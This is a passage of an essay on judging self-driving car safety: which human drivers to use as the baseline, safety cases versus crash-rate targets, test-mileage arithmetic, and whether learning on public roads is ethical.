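Whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver depends on which drivers it is compared with. *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), a British government release on WiredGov, describes the standard as higher than that of the average human driver, but the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such drivers account for 10 percent of the distance but 60 percent of injury crashes, the other drivers have injury crashes at only 44 percent of the average rate. A car with 30 percent fewer injury crashes than average would then still be more dangerous than a careful driver. Companies and regulators therefore need to say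 which drivers they mean, but reliable crash data for careful drivers alone are hard to obtain.

A reviewed argument doesn't reduce safety to one number, and reviewers can consider hazards that haven't yet caused an accident. But the result depends on how competent the reviewers are and how much the manufacturer shows them. Fixed rates are easier for outsiders to check, though usually only after the cars have driven a long way.

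According to Burton and McDermid, Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation proposed that one regulator review a safety case before launch and another compare accident rates with a target afterwards. If only one manufacturer missed the target, the regulator would work with that company, but if all of them did, the technical rules might need changing.

For a target of one event per 10 million hours, the 3/p rule requires 30 million hours without an event. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would need about 82 years to reach that total, while 10,000 cars in service driving the same daily hours would need ten months. A regulator could therefore learn things from the cars in service that it could not learn from the test cars, but only because the public was already sharing the road with the cars in service.

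### The ethics of learning on public roads

The strongest moral objection to the outer loop is that it puts people at risk without their consent. A buyer can read about a car's limits and decide whether to accept them, but a pedestrian has no such choice and may be the person who reveals an unknown triggering condition. Even if the process is called "continuous assurance", some of its evidence may consist of injuries.

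The usual reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. Pedestrians don't consent to the risks from human drivers either, and at the 2024 American rate, human drivers would cause about 12 deaths over a billion miles. If an automated fleet would cause half as many, delaying it would lead to six more deaths for every billion miles it could have driven. If it would cause twice as many, launching it early would lead to 12 more deaths over the same distance. With only these two possibilities, launching would increase expected deaths if the chance of the second were more than one in three.

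A manufacturer can start with far fewer than a billion miles. Over 10 million miles, even the bad fleet would cause only about 0.12 more deaths on average than human drivers. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 38 injury crashes, based on Waymo's benchmark. A fleet with half that rate would have about 19 and one with double the rate about 75, a difference that a regulator could easily detect. A small launch can therefore provide a lot of information with fairly little expected harm, if injury crashes are a reasonable guide to deaths. It is still a poor way to find very rare failures that kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

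The harm from delay also depends on the domain. In BMW's illustrative figures for traffic jams, human drivers cause ten deaths in a billion hours, so a perfect system would save one life for every 100 million hours of use. Saving lives is therefore little reason to rush such a system onto the road. The argument against delay is much stronger for types of driving that kill many people today, but engineers often find safety claims hardest to support for those types.

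I think the objection succeeds against releasing a poorly understood system widely and waiting for accident reports. It is much weaker against a small, restricted launch after thorough testing, if someone independent sees the data and can stop the cars. Monitoring alone isn't enough, since Uber recorded its operators but rarely checked the recordings.
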